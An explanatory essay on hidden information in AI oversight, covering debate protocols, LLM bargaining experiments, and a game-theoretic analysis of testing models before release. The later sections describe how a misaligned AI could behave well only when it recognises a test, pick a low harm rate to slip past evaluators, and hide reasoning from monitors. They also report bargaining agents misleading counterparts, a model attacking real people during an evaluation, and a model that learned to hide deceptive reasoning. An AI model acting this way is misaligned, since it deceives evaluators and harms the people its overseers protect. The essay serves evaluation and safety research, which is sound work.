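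Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Suppose Ann claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number $X$ and says that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would need to locate a factor to know which. If he guesses, Ann splits the range he chose again. The smaller factor has about 1,000 binary digits, so the chance that he guesses correctly every time is about 1 in $2^{1000}$.

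Everyone in this debate can see the number and every statement, so by the earlier test of imagining that everyone sees everything, the problem is computation, not hidden information. Bob can also prove that the quick test works, but Ann can reply that his proof must contain a mistake, even though she can't say where. The judge then sees two long arguments, and almost every step the judge checks in either one is correct.

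Barnes and Christiano do not think this lie would succeed, because Bob might persuade the judge that mistakes in his proof would be much easier to find than factors. They were more worried by physics arguments without such an obvious difference in difficulty. To build one, a liar picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Eventually the liar either is defending something true or has enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. As far as the researchers could tell, a liar could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, and they give examples for three.

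Honest debaters also ran into the problem by accident. One researcher argued both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was fairly sure that an argument based on pressure was wrong, because its conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but she could not find the faulty step.

These arguments greatly reduce the theorems' practical value. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time calculations, the judge can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. A problem is in MA if one debater could write out a complete proof of reasonable length and a checker who makes some random choices could verify it. Hiding information from the debaters would not help them find a mistake that is too hard to locate.

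### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob does not have to find the mistake. Ann, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Ann then chooses a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller claims until a human can judge the last one.

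Suppose Ann splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true but that exactly one is false, so he can reject the whole claim without rejecting any particular part of it.

If Ann says that Bob's 90% is too low for one of the subclaims, and a human then judges it, she gains $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is

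$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Ann can profit only if she knows something about the subclaims that Bob's probabilities don't reflect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, Bob can use a limited amount of extra computation to find probabilities that Ann can hardly tell from the truth on average.

Under the new rules, Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, so an honest prover needs an argument that survives small errors. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. If ten subclaims must all be true, then $\rho$ is 10, since a 10% chance of error in each could mean that exactly one is wrong each time. A conclusion based on a majority of studies is more stable. If two-thirds of the studies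 support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4.

For arguments with $d$ levels of splitting, the main theorem has two parts.

- If Ann can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is $\rho$-stable, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. The theorem allows for a small share of questions where these conditions fail.
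- Whatever strategy Ann uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to $\Pr(\text{Ann is right})/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where a smaller $\eta$ requires more computation.

Ann therefore does best by giving correct answers she can support with stable arguments. The second part holds even if she uses unstable or obfuscated arguments, so the method rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

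Small rewards and heavy computation limit this approach. With three levels, Ann's guaranteed reward is 1/256 if $\rho$ is 4 and 1/10,000 if $\rho$ is 10. Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The proof also assumes that both debaters have the full question and that Bob can consult Ann's strategy at every step of his calculation. That may be reasonable when both are copies of one model, but it would not be for an outside auditor facing a company's private system. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error, and the statements above come from the July 2026 version.

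### Debate with human and AI judges

Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments by three teams, led by Michael (2023), Khan (2024) and Kenton (2024). When the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. With human advisers, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

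Assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than it might be in use. A judge who always trusts the adviser will then be right 50% of the time. If the adviser instead chose its own answers and was correct 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 90% of the time. Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, is therefore the better comparison for a deployed system.

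*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with more capable advisers and became less accurate as a result. In other work it describes, the strongest alternative to debate was showing the judge separate arguments for both answers, so some of debate's advantage may come from the judge hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

Several of these experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only the quotes they chose, which a program had checked. This follows a suggestion by Irving and colleagues to give debaters information that the judge lacks, in place of greater ability, so that researchers could test debate before AI systems became better than people at most tasks.

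The substitution makes the results harder to interpret. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an earlier criticism that hidden passages and verified quotes limit how well these experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts. A quote can settle a question about a story, much as a revealed pixel can settle a question about a photo, but it can't help a judge who has the whole text and doesn't understand the argument.

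The 2026 study instead used questions that its judges found hard because they lacked expertise. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics before the debate and used the same debater throughout, so that differences in ability came only from the judges. Debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models. This matters for training because people do not have time to judge millions of debates, so Irving and colleagues proposed using AI models that predict human verdicts for most of them. A model that does not learn from a debate as people do could give the wrong reward.

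However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a weaker model acting as judge scores a stronger model's answers better after reading a critic's argument. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so this benefit did not depend on revealing a hidden text. The paper also describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. Success fell for all four as the overseen system became stronger.

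### Chess advisers who may be lying

In debate, everyone knows that the debaters want to win. In an experiment on the online forum LessWrong, only the advisers' aims were hidden. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a person played against the chess program Komodo 12 with help from three advisers. One adviser was honest and the other two were trying to make the player lose. Someone else had assigned the roles at random and told each adviser privately.

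A player who trusts one of these advisers at random picks the honest one a third of the time. A majority vote could be worse, because the two liars can agree on the same bad move. The player can already see the whole board, so showing them more of the game would not help. They could avoid being misled if they had the skill to evaluate the advice or knew which adviser was honest.

A single game cannot show how often liars succeed. The player might lose to Komodo because of the liars, because the honest adviser was too weak, or because the player misunderstood good advice.

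Debate may let the player compare advice without knowing who is honest. If one adviser recommends a move and another objects, they can play out the position on a spare board, with the objector taking Komodo's side. The player then only has to judge the final position, which may be as simple as seeing who has lost a queen. This could still fail if the honest adviser is weaker than the liars and can't find the reply that refutes a bad move.

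## Negotiation and testing of deployed agents

A debate's designers choose its rules, but a company that lets an AI agent bargain with suppliers, or that tests a new model before release, has to work out which game the agent is playing. Two bargaining agents share some interests, and each has a price limit that the other cannot see. In a test before release, the evaluator cannot see the model's reasons, and the model lacks the information to tell whether its task is real.

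### How a worthwhile trade fails

Suppose Bob is selling a bicycle to Ann. Each values it at some amount between $0 and $100, with all amounts equally likely, and knows only their own value. Bob's value is $30 and Ann's is $52, so any price in between would leave both better off.

They each write down a price. If Ann's bid is at least as high as Bob's ask, she buys the bicycle at the price halfway between. Honest figures would give a price of $41. But a lower bid brings the price down whenever the trade still goes through, so Ann understates her value, and Bob overstates his for the same reason. In the standard equilibrium of this game, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described in 1983, a buyer with value $v$ and a seller with value $c$ write

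$$\text{bid} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + 8\tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{ask} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + 25.$$

Ann bids $43 and Bob asks $45, so they miss a trade worth $22. Under these policies, they trade only if Ann's value is at least $25 above Bob's. That rules out 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so the loss is only about 16% of the possible gains.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a cleverer rule cannot remove this kind of loss. If the two ranges of values overlap and every value in them is possible, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

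- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else has to put in money.
- Telling the truth is each side's best policy if the other is truthful.
- The item always ends up with whoever values it more.

A broker could meet every condition except the second. Whenever Ann's stated value is higher than Bob's, she pays his stated value and he receives hers. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both tell the truth. But the broker collects $30 from Ann and pays Bob $52, and over many such meetings it would lose an average of $16.67 per meeting. The proof shows that every truthful rule that makes every worthwhile trade needs at least this much subsidy on average.

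The loss requires both hidden information and mixed interests. If Ann and Bob shared a payoff, they would tell each other their values. If they could see each other's values, they could settle on $41, though they might still haggle over the price. The loss also depends on the overlap between sellers' and buyers' possible values. If every seller's value were below $50 and every buyer's above it, both sides would always accept a fixed price of $50.

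### Language models that haggle

In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of a language model bargain with each other over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer and seller each sent a message and a price every round, for up to six rounds, and traded at the midpoint of their prices as soon as the bid reached the ask. The researchers varied which side knew the other's price limit. Each of five models played 80 games in every condition.

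The models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of games, regardless of who had which information. This does not contradict the theorem, because the ranges of sellers' and buyers' limits did not overlap. For rice, sellers' limits lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and buyers' between $2.10 and $3.00, so every seller and buyer could accept a price of $2.10.

The division of the gains was more surprising, because the language model that knew only its own limit did better than the one that knew both. In related bargaining games, theory predicts that the side that knows both limits will capture most of the gains.

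| Model | Share of the gains for an uninformed buyer | Share for an uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The opening offers explain much of this. In about two-thirds of games, the uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other side's real limit, which a better-informed bargainer would have known was hopeless. The informed side opened more moderately and then conceded more.

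The informed agents did try to mislead. A judge model scored their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one game, a seller whose limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts an information asymmetry as exploited only if the better-informed agent gains from it and leaves others, or the group, worse off. By that standard, these agents were dishonest but did not exploit their information advantage.

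When Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded the small model Qwen3-8B only for its profit, it made better deals but became less honest. When they trained both sides together, bargaining became aggressive and favoured the seller, and the pair's total gains were smaller than before training. Self-play therefore did not lead to a fair or efficient split, which is consistent with its results in other games with mixed interests.

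In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem, in which neither side knew the other's limit or whether any deal was possible. Five leading models played each other as both buyer and seller in 15,000 negotiations. The model that won the largest share of the gains also had the highest deal rate. It opened far from its limit and conceded gradually. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer.

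Even the strongest agents missed some worthwhile deals. Bergemann and colleagues cite the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem as context, but it may only partly explain the missed deals. Some models also accepted prices that lost them money or failed to walk away when no good deal existed. These were mistakes, since every agent knew its own limit. A comparison with games in which both limits were visible would show how much of the loss comes from hidden information.

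People may bargain better under private information than theory suggests. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes laboratory experiments in which people with private information usually agreed without much delay. It also cites a 2026 finding that language models are more inclined than people to reach agreement, which makes trade more efficient but may make the split less equal.

### A market where agents can ask

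In a larger market, an agent can sometimes get the information it lacks by asking. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which assistant agents shopped on behalf of customers and service agents answered for businesses. The assistants did not know at first which businesses could meet a request or at what price, and the businesses did not know the customers' budgets or preferences. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

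A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's payoff was

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where $P$ is the price paid, $F$ is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and $V$ is twice the usual price of the items. If the dish usually costs $11, buying it for $10 at a suitable restaurant is worth $12 to the customer. Buying it for $10 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses $10.

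Most of the commercial models tested did better than a shopper who knew nothing about seating or music and picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. When the researchers gave the assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. These two models therefore recovered most of the missing information through conversation once the right businesses were on the list.

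When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total payoff fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants still contacted only a few businesses, and they tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. None of this is due to hidden information, since the assistants could have asked and waited. Models newer than these, which date from 2025, may also search longer before accepting an offer.

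### Disclosure with conditions attached

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names miscoordination, deception and conflict as the main dangers of private information among AI agents. The failed bicycle sale is a mild case of conflict. The conflict would be costly if failing to agree led to a lawsuit or a price war, and each side overstated how well it could do without a deal.

Proof of private values would help, as it does when sellers with good certificates show them and buyers infer that the other sellers have none. But in bargaining, it is risky to be the first to disclose. If Bob proves that his value is $30 while Ann's is still hidden, she can offer $31 and refuse to pay more.

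In 2022, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a solution that software agents could use more easily than people. A program could disclose its private information only to a program that will disclose its own and then follow an agreed plan. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) outlines how this could work. Each program usually simulates the others before it acts. If they follow the plan, it does too, and if one deviates, it holds that program to the lowest payoff it can. To stop the programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small chance of following the plan without simulating the others.

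For the bicycle, the plan might be to reveal both values and, whenever Ann's is higher, trade at the price halfway between them. Ann and Bob would then trade at $41 and gain $11 each. The plan needs its penalty for deviating, which is a refusal to trade. A buyer who values the bicycle at $100 expects to gain $25 from this plan but about $28 from the sealed bids described earlier, so without the penalty she would keep her value secret.

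DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, such programs can reach fully efficient outcomes in equilibrium. This is compatible with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, which assumes that neither side can verify the other's reports.

The approach has a practical weakness, because an agent can prove only what it contains. Ann's agent could show that its instructions say to pay at most $52, but Ann could have typed $43 instead. She would have the same reason as before to understate her value, and the lie would now be in the instructions. Companies may also refuse to let a trading partner run or read their agents, whereas a developer testing its own model already has that access.

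### A test with two types of AI

An evaluator tests an AI to find out whether it is aligned, and releases it only if it behaves well. An aligned AI always does its task properly. A misaligned one aims to do harm after release, for example by planting security flaws in code, and has no preference about how it behaves in the test.

The evaluator does not know the AI's type, so the game has incomplete information. If the AI cannot tell a test from a real task, the game also has imperfect information, and the two situations form one information set for the AI.

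Suppose there is one test and one real task, and a misaligned AI earns 1 point for doing harm after release and nothing otherwise. If it can recognise the test, it behaves well there, does harm afterwards and earns the full point. If it can't, it has to use the same probability of harm, $p$, in both. Its average score is then $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, so it fails the test half the time. An evaluator who initially thought the AI equally likely to be aligned or misaligned would put the chance of misalignment at one third after a pass.

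Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, analyse a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. If an evaluator assumes that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time whatever the circumstances, 1,000 clean tests would put the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant would choose its rate, $p$, with the tests in mind. If it cannot recognise them, the rate that maximises $(1-p)^{1000}\,p$ is $1/1001$.

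The table compares this case with two others. In the middle row, a tenth of real tasks contain something no test contains, such as a payment that clears at a real bank. The starting estimate is again 50%.

| What a misaligned AI can recognise | Chance of passing every test | Insecure programs after release | Estimated chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 | 27% |
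| A tenth of real tasks | 100% | 1,000 | 50% |
| Every test and every real task | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

In the middle case, the AI behaves well unless it is certain that the task is real, so more tests would not help. More tests might help if the giveaways were in the tests instead, because the AI would then think a task without a giveaway was probably real, and a test without one could catch it misbehaving. All of these figures also assume that the evaluator recognises an insecure program. A flaw that looks like an honest mistake, or that nobody notices, would pass even a perfectly realistic test.

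### Do models recognise tests?

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published findings on how easily overseers can tell what AI models are doing. The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

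The 96% figure shows how often the model raised the question, not how well it could answer it. If it also raised the question in 96% of real tasks, doing so would not help it tell tests from real tasks. A fair measure has to include both. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's tendency to raise the question from its ability to answer it correctly, and examines both in four earlier models.

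Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Suspecting that it is being tested can therefore make a model less careful.

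The evidence on how much test awareness changes behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas a strategic misaligned AI would do better in them. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, while giving it a false aim made them substantially worse.

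In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but only from 57% to 53% for the slightly older Fable 5.1. This may fit Hsu and Arnesen's result, since the line also hints at what the test measures. But peralice tested only one task and calls the work very tentative.

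### Less reasoning on the page

Evaluators have relied on models' written reasoning to see why they act, but there is now less of it. AISI estimated the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out its working, measured by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested had reached about six minutes.

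Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being asked. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening faster than they expected.

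Longer tasks still require more reasoning than a model can do without writing it down, so the written record remains useful. But if a model solves a six-minute problem without showing any work, an evaluator can no longer infer much from the absence of suspicious reasoning in the record.

### What a developer can see that a poker player cannot

The comparison with poker leaves out an important difference in access. Developers have a model's logs, its weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations, and they can run it again from any point with one detail changed. A poker player cannot see what an opponent is thinking, or replay a hand against an identical copy that has no memory of the first game.

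Replaying a situation can reveal things that a log does not. In simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. The replays make it much less convincing that the model had simply mistaken its targets for simulated ones, an explanation that a reader of the original log might have accepted.

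Activations can reveal test awareness that a model does not write down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for it in Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for interpreting activations reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored test awareness as absent, present or linked to a specific choice. Awareness was linked to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% in three earlier models. cheema points out that these figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse.

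Researchers can find that out by suppressing the activity and seeing what changes. In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov reports that when Anthropic did this with the earlier Mythos Preview, the model became slightly but consistently more willing to help with misuse and to deceive.

In the two-type game, successful suppression would move a misaligned AI from the bottom row of the table to the top row. The AI could no longer tell tests from real tasks, so tests would again have a good chance of catching it. But the method has to remove every trace of the distinction, and researchers need to check that it does not change behaviour for unrelated reasons. They could reasonably compare it with suppressing another pattern of similar strength.

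Taylor, who led the AISI report, wrote in a personal comment that researchers can also usually find a hidden goal when they have deliberately given it to a model and the model is aware of it. Taylor warns that today's models may be an easy case. Someone who planted a goal also knows there is one to find, while an ordinary evaluator does not. Kovařík and colleagues expect readings of a model's internals to be harder to fool than ordinary tests, but not immune. Training a model against these readings could make them less reliable. They note that when OpenAI penalised one of its models for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs of deception but kept the unwanted behaviour.

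Access also depends on who is overseeing the agent. An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read answers is much closer to the poker player's position than the developer is. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires tests that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming (Apollo Research, 2026). Such deception is hard to rule out from answers alone. A customer bargaining with another company's agent usually has no such access.

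For a developer with full access, the model's reasons are arguably no longer hidden information. The developer can see every number that produced the model's answer, as a chess player can see every piece on the board, but still has to work out what the numbers mean. This is progress, because better tools and more computation can help with that task. For now, though, a developer looking at billions of activations is worse off than a novice looking at a chess game, because the novice knows what the pieces do.

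A model that could see everything the evaluator sees could distinguish tests from real tasks. The evaluator needs to see into the model while keeping it uncertain about whether it is being tested, so good testing depends on hidden information even though hidden information also limits it.
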